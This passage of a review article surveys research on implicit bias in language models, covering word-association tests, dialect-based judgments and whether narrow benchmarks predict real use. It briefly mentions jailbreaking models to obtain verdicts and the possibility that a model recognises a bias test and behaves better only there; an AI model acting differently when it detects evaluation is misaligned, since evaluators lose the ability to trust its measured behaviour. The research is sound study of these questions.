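| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The reductions for GPT and Claude were statistically significant, and the changes for Gemini and Llama were not. The Claude reduction is more convincing than the GPT one because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models and may differ in other ways that affect the score. The Llama result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the researchers told the model to think step by step but also to write nothing except the word pairs.

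The effect of reasoning also varied a lot between topics. With reasoning, Claude's score for gender and careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028, but its score for pairing "light" skin with pleasant words stayed at 0.998. In the GPT pair, the score for age rose from 0.467 to 0.752. Claude's score for body weight went from −0.131 to −0.719, so with reasoning it mostly paired "fat" with the pleasant words and "thin" with the unpleasant ones, which looks more like overcorrection than neutrality.

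Reasoning might lower the scores by making models rely less on word associations in general, or by bringing in what they learned in post-training about how to treat social groups. To separate these explanations, Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment in which models had to pair pleasant and unpleasant words with either a neutral word like "cause", which usually appears near unpleasant words, or a word like "restore", which usually appears in pleasant contexts.

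When the models were asked directly, their ratings of the two groups of neutral words did not differ significantly. In the pairing task without reasoning, they tended to match "restore" and similar words with pleasant words. Reasoning did not significantly change this tendency for any model, though the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly. This counts against the idea that reasoning weakens word associations in general, because it should have lowered these scores too.

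The results fit the post-training explanation, but Apsel and Jones didn't check it by examining the models' written reasoning. They also warn that a reasoning model may score better on this test and still be biased in other ways. For example, a model might identify a list of names and job words as a bias test and avoid stereotyped answers there, but not take the same care when summarising a CV.

In the medical study, DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model. However, Jia and colleagues found that the written reasoning often justified a biased choice with a plausible medical argument, for example that a group had historically been less compliant.

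### Tests on newer models

In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) followed the human test more closely. They gave a model one word at a time and had it choose between two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". For a career word, the first pairing was correct. In the other half of the test, the options were "Male + Family" and "Female + Career", so a model that associates men with careers might make more mistakes.

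Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate in the half that went against the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points for GPT-5, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Each half had only 80 words.

GPT-5 may still associate men with careers. A person with that association can sort every word correctly, and the human test detects the association only because the person sorts more slowly. Cohen and Kincaid measured mistakes, not speed, so a capable model could get nearly everything right whatever its associations. They say that finding no difference does not prove neutrality, and that the results may change as companies update their models.

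Newer models still show associations in the original pairing task. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used the task to test whether models associate Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with people from migrant backgrounds. The models did so consistently, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Dutch participants made the same association. It is partly accurate, because Straattaal developed among young people in immigrant communities, so a high score on this test doesn't by itself indicate prejudice.

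### Is the human test a good model to copy?

Critics of the human test doubt that it predicts a person's behavior well. Scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their own attitudes, and Apsel and Jones cite a 2015 paper by Oswald and colleagues that describes the test's power to predict ethnic and racial discrimination as small. If the original test predicts behavior poorly, its decades of use in psychology are no reason to expect a version for language models to predict it well.

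One reply is that the test for models measures something different from the human test. A model has no meaningful reaction time and simply writes down its choices. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), which tested 24 models, therefore describes its scores as measures of explicit associations between words, not of unconscious attitudes. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with human ones. This only partly answers the objection. The weaknesses of the human test don't apply to the test for models, but its credibility doesn't carry over either, so evidence that the test for models predicts behavior has to come from models. So far that evidence is fairly thin.

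*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) applies the same measure to people and models. It uses free associations, the first three words that people or models gave in response to each of about 12,000 cue words. The researchers linked each cue to its responses to form a network, then started a simulated signal at a word like "woman" or "man" and calculated how much of it reached words such as "compassionate" and "forceful".

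The human network had stronger gender stereotypes than the networks of the three models (versions of Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku). On religion, the models were more biased than people. For example, all three linked "muslim" with more positive words than people did, which the researchers think may result from fine-tuning to correct a bias.

### The double meaning of "black" and "white"

The highest scores in the original study came from pairing pleasant and unpleasant words with "white" and "black", or with "light" and "dark". GPT-4 scored 0.998 on both. But English also uses these words for colours and moods, as in "a black day", and the prompt doesn't mention people, so a model could pair "tragic" with "black" without associating anything bad with Black people.

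Other results in the study's appendix support this objection. When the researchers replaced the colour words with surnames, GPT-4's score for Black and white Americans was −0.003. An earlier, smaller trial had given 0.321. But the surnames were weak clues to race, since one of the names for Black Americans was Johnson, which is also very common among white Americans.

The objection doesn't apply to the gender tests, because "Ben" and "Julia" have no such second meaning, and GPT-4 still scored 0.762 on careers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the words "transgender" and "cisgender", which are also unambiguous. Its seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish. For race, Jia and colleagues give "African American patients" and "Caucasian patients" as their labels, and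 GPT-4o scored 0.997 on whether patients comply with treatment. In the word networks, "african" had more negative associations than the other ethnic labels in all three models.

So the models seem to have some negative associations with race, but the scores for "black" and "white" probably exaggerate them. Even an unambiguous label can pick up negative associations for reasons other than contempt. People often write about transgender people or African countries in connection with violence, discrimination or poverty, and a sympathetic article about discrimination still puts the group's name near unpleasant words.

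### Does a forced choice matter in ordinary use?

A word association test may draw out associations that would never affect an ordinary answer, because the prompt makes the model divide words such as "salary" and "wedding" between two names without comment, which few people ask a chatbot to do. Cohen and Kincaid list this as a limitation of their test.

Results from GPT-4 suggest that the question format affects bias. Its decisions were less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. In the one-person format, on a scale from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes), its approval for leading a career workshop was nearly equal, at 1.00 for men and 0.94 for women. For a workshop on home life, approval was still lower for men, at 0.69 compared with 1.00 for women.

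But people do use models to make comparisons, for example when they ask which of two applicants to interview. Abramski and colleagues also found gender stereotypes in free associations, where the model didn't have to choose between a man and a woman. That makes it less likely that the forced choice creates the associations, although people don't ordinarily ask chatbots to list word associations either.

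The pairing test can also miss biased decisions. GPT-4 scored about zero with the Black and white surnames, but when the decision test indicated ethnicity by accent, it gave the applicant with an African accent the lower-status job 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues recommend the pairing test only as a first indicator of where to look for discrimination. They don't think every score should be zero, because a model that had never learned these associations might not recognise a stereotype when asked to check a text for one.

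## Do models judge people by the dialect they write in?

People reveal their dialect when they write to a chatbot, and it can suggest their race, region or schooling even if they mention none of these. In a word association test, by contrast, the researcher has to put a name or a group label into the prompt. Most studies of dialect bias concern African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. More recent studies cover German dialects and Nigerian varieties of English.

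### The same words in two voices

Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, have measured attitudes to dialects since 1960 with the matched guise technique. Listeners hear the same content in two dialects, accents or languages and rate each speaker on traits such as intelligence. In the most controlled version, one person makes both recordings. Since the content doesn't change, a difference in the ratings suggests an attitude to the dialect or the people who speak it.

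*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in standard English. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), an interview with two researchers, mentions similar results from American experiments, from the late 1990s onwards, in which people phoned landlords about advertised flats. The landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about their income.

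### From recordings to probabilities

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models and called their version matched guise probing. They used tweets in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and translations into standard English, where "I be" becomes "I am". In the grammar of African American English, this "be" marks something that happens regularly.

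1. Put the original tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each adjective on a list, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", as the next word.
3. Do the same with the standard English version.
4. For each adjective, divide the first probability by the second, take the logarithm, and average the results over all the pairs.

association score = average of log [p(adjective after African American English) ÷ p(adjective after standard English)]

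In an invented example, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.006 after a tweet in African American English and 0.004 after its standard English translation. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.41. For a second tweet, the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.75 and its logarithm is about −0.29. The score is the average of the two logarithms, about 0.06, which means that "lazy" is typically about 6% more probable after African American English. A score below zero would link the word more strongly with standard English. The scores are relative, so a positive one doesn't mean that the model would probably call the writer lazy, and in this example the probability of "lazy" never exceeds 0.6%.

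Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 translated pairs and another 2,000 tweets that were not translations of each other. They tested 12 models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and repeated the measurements with several prompts.

### Adjectives, jobs and sentences

The adjectives came from a series of surveys, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought most typical of various ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. The models' associations matched the later surveys less well, and matched the 2012 survey barely better than chance.

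When the prompt named a race instead of quoting a tweet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked Black people only with positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", although their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues call bias about a named race overt and bias about a dialect covert, which correspond to explicit and implicit bias.

They also describe the implicit stereotypes as more negative than any ever recorded in people. That comparison is fairly loose, because survey respondents chose the traits that best described a group, whereas the models' adjectives were the ones whose probability rose most from one version of a tweet to another.

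For jobs, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4% or 5% less probable after African American English (assuming natural logarithms). The jobs with the weakest links to the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a university degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier and guard, and several jobs in entertainment also scored highly. Jobs more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have less prestige, but the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

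The last experiments were hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The sentencing gap is smaller in percentage points but larger in relative terms, at about a fifth more death sentences.

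### What size and human feedback change

Larger models had stronger implicit stereotypes, even though they were better at predicting text in African American English and had weaker explicit stereotypes. But the top size group apparently contained only GPT-3.5, which was also the only model in the size comparison trained with human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between responses to guide post-training. This makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of training in that group.

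Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of training with human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The table shows how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

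The explicit stereotypes became much more positive, and the implicit ones did not change significantly. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with human feedback show stronger implicit prejudice. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the measured rise in implicit stereotype strength, from 0.153 to 0.187, could easily be chance. The gap between explicit and implicit bias grew mainly because the explicit answers improved.

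As with the word association tests, this is probably because developers have worked mainly on explicit bias. Common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat writers of the two dialects equally. The dialect is also scarce in pretraining text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately.

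Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested the effect of human feedback more directly by measuring the same models before and after training. They applied three training methods to Llama 3 8B and one of these to Mistral 7B. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of implicit bias much. The pattern also largely persisted when they translated the preference data into African American English to see whether more exposure to the dialect would help.

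The pattern differed somewhat from the one found in 2024. Llama 3 linked both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. Its explicit associations with African Americans were also negative on average, as were those of every other model in the study. The experiment therefore supports the finding that preference training leaves implicit bias largely in place, but it only partly replicates the stereotypes. The training runs were also much smaller than a commercial developer's.

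### Newer models and German dialects

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite, less articulate and more aggressive. The gaps were larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately, though this was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

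The researchers then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score the standard version had received. This narrowed the gaps on some traits, such as sophistication, when the models rated tweets one at a time. The improvement did not hold consistently when the models rated the two versions side by side.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with translations into standard German. The researchers adapted Bai and colleagues' two tests, replacing the names with passages by "Writer A" and "Writer B". Ten models divided adjectives between the two writers and made recommendations, such as which writer should visit a job-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

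GPT-5 Mini, the only commercial model in the study, scored the maximum of 1.0 for linking dialect writers with words like "uneducated". In the corresponding decisions it scored 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means about 95% of its recommendations followed the stereotype. Bui and colleagues also compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which is a fairer test of size than comparing different families. In decisions based on dialect text, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

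Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier, and the models' decisions reflected this positive stereotype. In the adjective task, however, several models linked dialect writers with words like "hostile".

Both studies found that naming the dialect usually made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues found positive explicit associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their prompts named a race rather than a dialect. Developers have trained models to be careful with words like "Black", but have probably given much less attention to phrases like "writes in Bavarian dialect", so we shouldn't assume that explicit bias is always smaller than implicit bias.

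None of these results suggests that dialect bias has disappeared from newer models. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models, because GPT-5 Mini is small and most of the others are open-weight.

Dialect bias can also affect how models continue or score what people say. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on real text such as "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five favored continuations in standard English. In a University of Washington study of spoken interviews and tests, reported by Schlosser in *Accent bias* (2026), models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

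### Nigerian English and the Canadian network

A comparison between African American English and standard American English leaves open whether a model is reacting to race or to social prestige, because the two dialects differ in both. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties to help separate them. Nigerian Standard English is the language of government, national news and the educated elite, while Nigerian Pidgin is an everyday language with less prestige. A model that reacts mainly to race should mark down both Nigerian varieties, and one that reacts mainly to prestige should be harder on Pidgin. (A model might also mark down both because they are foreign to it.)

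Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties. They measured how strongly ten open-weight models linked the writers, as possible tenants, neighbours or roommates, with words like "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. The work won a best paper award at a conference on AI ethics in October 2026.

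In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 score news texts for professionalism. GPT-4 gave lower scores to the versions in Nigerian Standard English and described local features as "errors". The test used only four pairs of texts, so it shows little about how common such judgments are.

Another Canadian project focuses on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, mainly in West Africa. In November 2025, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR launched a network called Mitigating Dialect Bias, with members at universities in Canada and Nigeria. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the network will receive $700,000 over two years. One of its main concerns is that models mistake ordinary Pidgin for toxic or offensive language, which could lead social media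 platforms to remove harmless posts. The network plans to produce the first bias and safety tests for Pidgin, and free tools for auditing models and reducing the bias. It also plans to have people in Nigeria help evaluate the data and the models.

The network seems to have published little so far. Its page on CIFAR's website, *Mitigating Dialect Bias*, lists its aims and members but no finished test or tool. In September 2026 its two directors and a colleague were still calling for such tests in an editorial, *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South* (Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari, 2026). They wrote that the extent of bias against African varieties of English remains unknown. The Dalhousie study, published the following month, provides some of the missing evidence, but it covers judgments about housing, not the removal of posts.

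### Dialect, mistakes or topic?

People who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, so a model might be reacting to a tweet's topic rather than its dialect. The translated pairs largely rule this out, because both versions have the same meaning. Hofmann and colleagues got broadly similar results from the paired and unpaired tweets. In the German study, bias in the adjective task hardly varied with the subject of the article and was around 0.50 for both biography and geography.

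The pairs can still differ in more than dialect. The tweet about bad dreams has "cus" where its translation has "because", but speakers of other dialects also write "cus" casually. Part of the effect may therefore be a reaction to informal writing. Automated searches for hidden biases have found that formality and language proficiency also affect models. To narrow down the cause, Hofmann and colleagues examined individual features of the dialect, including the habitual "be", "ain't", and "finna" for something about to happen. Each feature evoked the stereotypes, to varying degrees, and texts with more of them evoked the stereotypes more strongly.

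Models might also be biased against any text that looks wrong. Bui and colleagues tested this by randomly altering about half the words in the standard German passages, for example by swapping a letter or deleting a word. On every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against real dialect than against the damaged text. Hofmann and colleagues ran a similar check and also tried other dialects, such as Appalachian English. They concluded that neither a general bias against errors nor a general bias against dialects could adequately explain their results.

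Random damage is an imperfect comparison, though, because a reader will probably take a scrambled word for a typing slip but may take "they be feeling" as a sign that the writer never learned standard grammar. If a model treats a correct dialect form as a mistake and then links the writer with "uneducated", the perceived error is part of how the prejudice works rather than an alternative explanation for it.

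*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models perform worse on texts in other dialects than on matched texts in standard English, even though they recognise the two as equivalent in meaning. The bias therefore does not seem to come simply from a failure to understand.

Together, the controls are fairly strong evidence that models react to dialect itself. They provide less evidence about which of a dialect's social associations matter, such as those with race, class or region.

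### How close are the tests to real decisions?

The mock trials were very different from real ones. The tweets, such as a remark about bad dreams, had nothing to do with a crime. Hofmann and colleagues compared the probabilities of words such as "convicted" and "acquitted", after adjusting for how likely each word was without the tweet, and counted the higher one as the decision, rather than having the models write verdicts. They note that some of the models would have needed jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions) to write such a judgment.

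The researchers left out other evidence to isolate the effect of dialect. That is a reasonable way to detect a bias, but the gap of 6.6 percentage points in convictions is not an estimate of what would happen in court. The gap might vanish if there were a confession or a solid alibi, though it might remain in a close case.

The job tests are somewhat closer to real uses. Some employers already use software to analyse applicants' social media posts, where people are more likely to write in dialect than in a CV. Ranking candidates also involves comparing them, and Kondapally and colleagues found larger gaps when models compared texts. But their models rated the content of tweets, not people. An employer would also normally know about an applicant's experience and qualifications, whereas the German decision task forced the models to send one writer to each stall using only a passage from Wikipedia.

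The housing scenario is more plausible, since a landlord might well use a model to screen messages that applicants wrote themselves. But the researchers measured how strongly the models associated a writer with certain adjectives, not whether they would reject the application. In Smith's interview, Abdullah argues that this kind of bias lies in a model's probabilities, not in the text it produces, so ordinary output tests will miss it. A landlord sees only the output, though, and a small shift in probability won't change the result for an applicant the model would clearly accept or reject. It could decide between two applicants who are nearly level.

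## Do narrow tests predict how a model behaves in real use?

Google and Anthropic have presented lower scores on a question-answering test of stereotypes as a sign that a new model was less biased than earlier ones (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, *Bias in Language Models*, 2025). A school that wants a model to write stories for children can rely on such a score only if models that do worse on the test also write more biased stories. Narrow tests can predict results very well on a slightly different version of the same task, but the evidence that they predict behavior on other tasks is weak.

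### Comparing two rankings

A narrow test has predictive validity if it puts models in roughly the same order as their behavior in real use does. Researchers often measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n models without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

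Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a narrow test, from least to most biased, and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 in real use. Four models differ by one place and the fifth has the same rank in both, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × 24), which is 0.8.

With only five models, a correlation of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of them would give a correlation of at least 0.8, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about one time in 15. A single model can also greatly change the result. If the model ranked most biased in real use had instead ranked least biased, and the others had each moved down a place, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to −0.2.

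Models may also do well on two tests for a reason unrelated to bias, such as being larger. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, therefore adjusts its correlations for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of test. Two of the bias studies below compare only seven or eight models, too few for such adjustments to work well.

### Early evidence from word vectors

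Before chatbots, many researchers tried to make software fairer by changing its word vectors, assuming that less biased vectors would lead to less biased programs. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made sets of vectors more or less biased, for example by removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text. They scored each set with Caliskan and colleagues' association test, then used the vectors to train programs that resolve pronouns in English and programs that detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

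No correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the finished program held across all the tasks and languages. In pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive for vectors from one algorithm, but there was none for vectors from another. For English hate speech detection, the correlation could be positive or negative depending on how the researchers had altered the vectors. They advised others to measure bias directly in the finished program.

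Part of the problem was that the tests measured different stereotypes. The vector tests covered careers and family, or science and the arts, while the pronoun test (WinoBias) covered particular jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments, but took the words for the vector test from the data for each task. Across 45 sets of vectors, the rank correlation for pronoun resolution was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 with the old word lists.

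Matching the words hardly helped with hate speech, where no correlation exceeded 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech, whereas WinoBias depends fairly directly on how closely a pronoun is associated with a job. The conditions for pronoun resolution were also favorable, because the researchers tested much the same words they had used to raise and lower the bias. Even so, vectors that scored zero for bias could produce a program that did noticeably worse on sentences that went against stereotypes.

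Results for early language models were similarly fragile. An earlier study had found that a measure of bias inside models correlated strongly with bias in practical tasks, but it used the same data for both measurements. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used different data for the internal measure, that measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in practical bias. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that the two kinds of measure did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between the tests and for noisy data.

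### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues asked whether a narrow test of gender stereotypes predicts what chatbots write in longer texts. In the narrow test, they gave a model a job title followed by "is", as in "accountant is". They added up the probabilities that the next word would be a male word, such as "he" or "boy", did the same for female words, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. They used the 40 jobs from WinoBias, half of which are held mostly by women, and calculated three scores.

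- Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share.
- Stereotype is the average of the share that matches the job's majority gender minus the share that doesn't.

In an invented example with three jobs, a model gives male words a share of 0.2 for nurse, 0.9 for carpenter and 0.7 for accountant. Subtracting the female share from the male share gives gaps of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. Neutrality is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.6, and skew is (−0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.2. Most American accountants are women, so the accountant gap goes against the stereotype and is subtracted, which makes the stereotype score (0.6 + 0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

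The researchers then had models write three kinds of text about people in the same jobs: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a user persona (a short sketch of an imaginary customer that designers use when planning a product), and a simple paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts of each kind for every job. The researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns and calculated the same three scores.

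They tested nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. They couldn't get the necessary word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison with the narrow test covers only seven models. The table gives the rank correlations between the narrow test and each realistic use.

| Realistic use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
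| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and four of the nine correlations are negative. The model that looked least biased on the narrow test was not the least biased in realistic use in any of the nine comparisons. The realistic uses did not predict each other either. Across all nine models, the average correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises.

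Seven models are too few to show that the narrow test has no predictive value. By the usual standard, a rank correlation from seven models must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. A result of 0.57 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. The failure to pick the least biased model is also weak evidence, because nine random guesses would all be wrong about a quarter of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. Lum and colleagues reasonably conclude that the evidence does not yet justify using standard tests as a proxy for bias in real use.

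The researchers treated the lowest skew score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would have had the best possible score. The neutrality score doesn't have this problem, and its three correlations average about −0.05. People also rarely write phrases like the prompt "nurse is she", so a more natural narrow test might have predicted real use better. The researchers did try ten wordings of the prompt on the Llama 2 models, but the correlations stayed low.

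### High correlations within one task

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different result. The researchers tested whether the biases a model shows when it continues a text persist when a user asks it a question. They used WinoBias with Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. One of their example sentences is "The flutist asked the drummer if she liked the composition." They had the model continue the words "The pronoun 'she' refers to the" and compared the probabilities of the two jobs. They also asked a multiple-choice question with the options the flutist, the drummer and "unknown".

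A job's bias score is how often the model picks that job when the pronoun is male minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. If a model picks the nurse in 20% of sentences with "he" and 80% of sentences with "she", the nurse's score is −60 percentage points. The Pearson correlation between the 40 jobs' scores in the two formats was at least 0.94 in every model. In Llama 3 8B, it was still at least 0.90 with 20 to 100 solved examples in the prompt.

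These correlations describe the pattern of bias across jobs, not the amount. If a model's score for every job halved, the correlation between the old and new scores would be 1. Something similar happened when the researchers gave 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes to Llama 3 8B, mostly about the jobs where it was most biased. Its average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, but the correlation with its original biases was still 0.91.

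Sivakumar and colleagues also looked at other groups, using a question-answering test. They report correlations of at least 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. These results are less convincing than the one for gender. For age, the researchers compared only two groups, "old" and "non-old", over five repeated runs. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two tight clusters of results will nearly always have a correlation close to 1 or −1. The researchers also reported only the categories with statistically significant results.

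### How both results can be true

The two studies don't contradict each other. *Bias after Prompting* changed the format of the question but kept the same sentences, and the model still had to decide whom a pronoun referred to. Lum and colleagues switched from having the model predict a single word to having it write a story, where its choice of a name or its post-training can also affect a character's gender. For example, post-training added many women to OLMo 3's life stories.

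The studies also compared different things. Sivakumar and colleagues compared jobs within one model, so their result helps predict whether a model that links carpenters with men in one format will do so in the other. It doesn't help a buyer who wants to know which of two models is more biased.

In their averages, Llama 3 70B was the least biased when the models continued a text, followed by Falcon, Mistral and Llama 3 8B. When the models answered questions after seeing three solved examples, the order was Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon and Mistral. The rank correlation between the two orders is only 0.4. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the rankings show that models can change places even when each one keeps nearly the same pattern of bias across jobs.

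That doesn't fully explain the gap between the studies. Lum and colleagues also compared jobs within each Llama 2 model and again found little correlation between the narrow test and the longer texts, so changing the task seems to matter too.

### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions, but GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) separated the tasks and tested eight newer models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. Each model divided 100 points between possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Models gave the higher-status outcomes between 6 and 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. All eight also gave those outcomes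 more points for elite surnames than for other rare surnames, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to unusual names.

The models then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with different surnames but the same relevant evidence. In five models, the difference in scores between elite and common surnames was within the limit the study had set in advance for practically zero. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between associations and decisions was 0.20, and the rank correlation was 0.07.

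These correlations are very uncertain, partly because there were only eight models. The decisions also hardly varied with surname, so there was little for the associations to predict. The result for Gemini 3.6 Flash is more informative. It had the largest association gap, at 62 points, but its decisions were practically the same for both groups. A model can evidently associate a surname with wealth without using that association when a profile contains better evidence. It might still use the surname when the profile contains little other evidence.

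### One model on seven tasks

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts on seven tasks. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. Some prompts were direct, such as asking whether a Brahmin (high in the Indian caste system) or a Chamar (low in it) should lead a temple committee. Others were indirect, such as asking the model to fill the gap in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice.

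The detailed results only partly support the abstract's claim that models resist stereotypes when the test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't. In the most direct task, where models chose between people, they refused 16.1% of prompts, but 98% of the choices they made were stereotyped. GPT-5.4 mini was more stereotyped on that task (1.00) than when completing sentences (0.574), the opposite of the pattern in the abstract. The claim fits better for another direct task, which asked which of two statements was more plausible. The average score there was 0.537, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156.

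Some of these differences come from the scoring. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. For completed sentences, another language model judged whether the text contained a stereotype, so there is no obvious score for chance. The scores also exclude refusals. If refusals counted as unbiased answers, GPT-5.4 mini's score for decisions would be at most 0.77, because it refused 22.9% of the prompts. But scoring probably can't explain all of the differences, and a developer could make the same model look good or bad by choosing the task.

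Refusal rates also depended on whether the stereotype was negative or positive. Models refused 8.7% of the gap-filling prompts that paired castes with negative descriptions such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive ones such as "pure". A test with only negative descriptions would therefore make models look more careful about caste than they are.

### Prompts that look like tests

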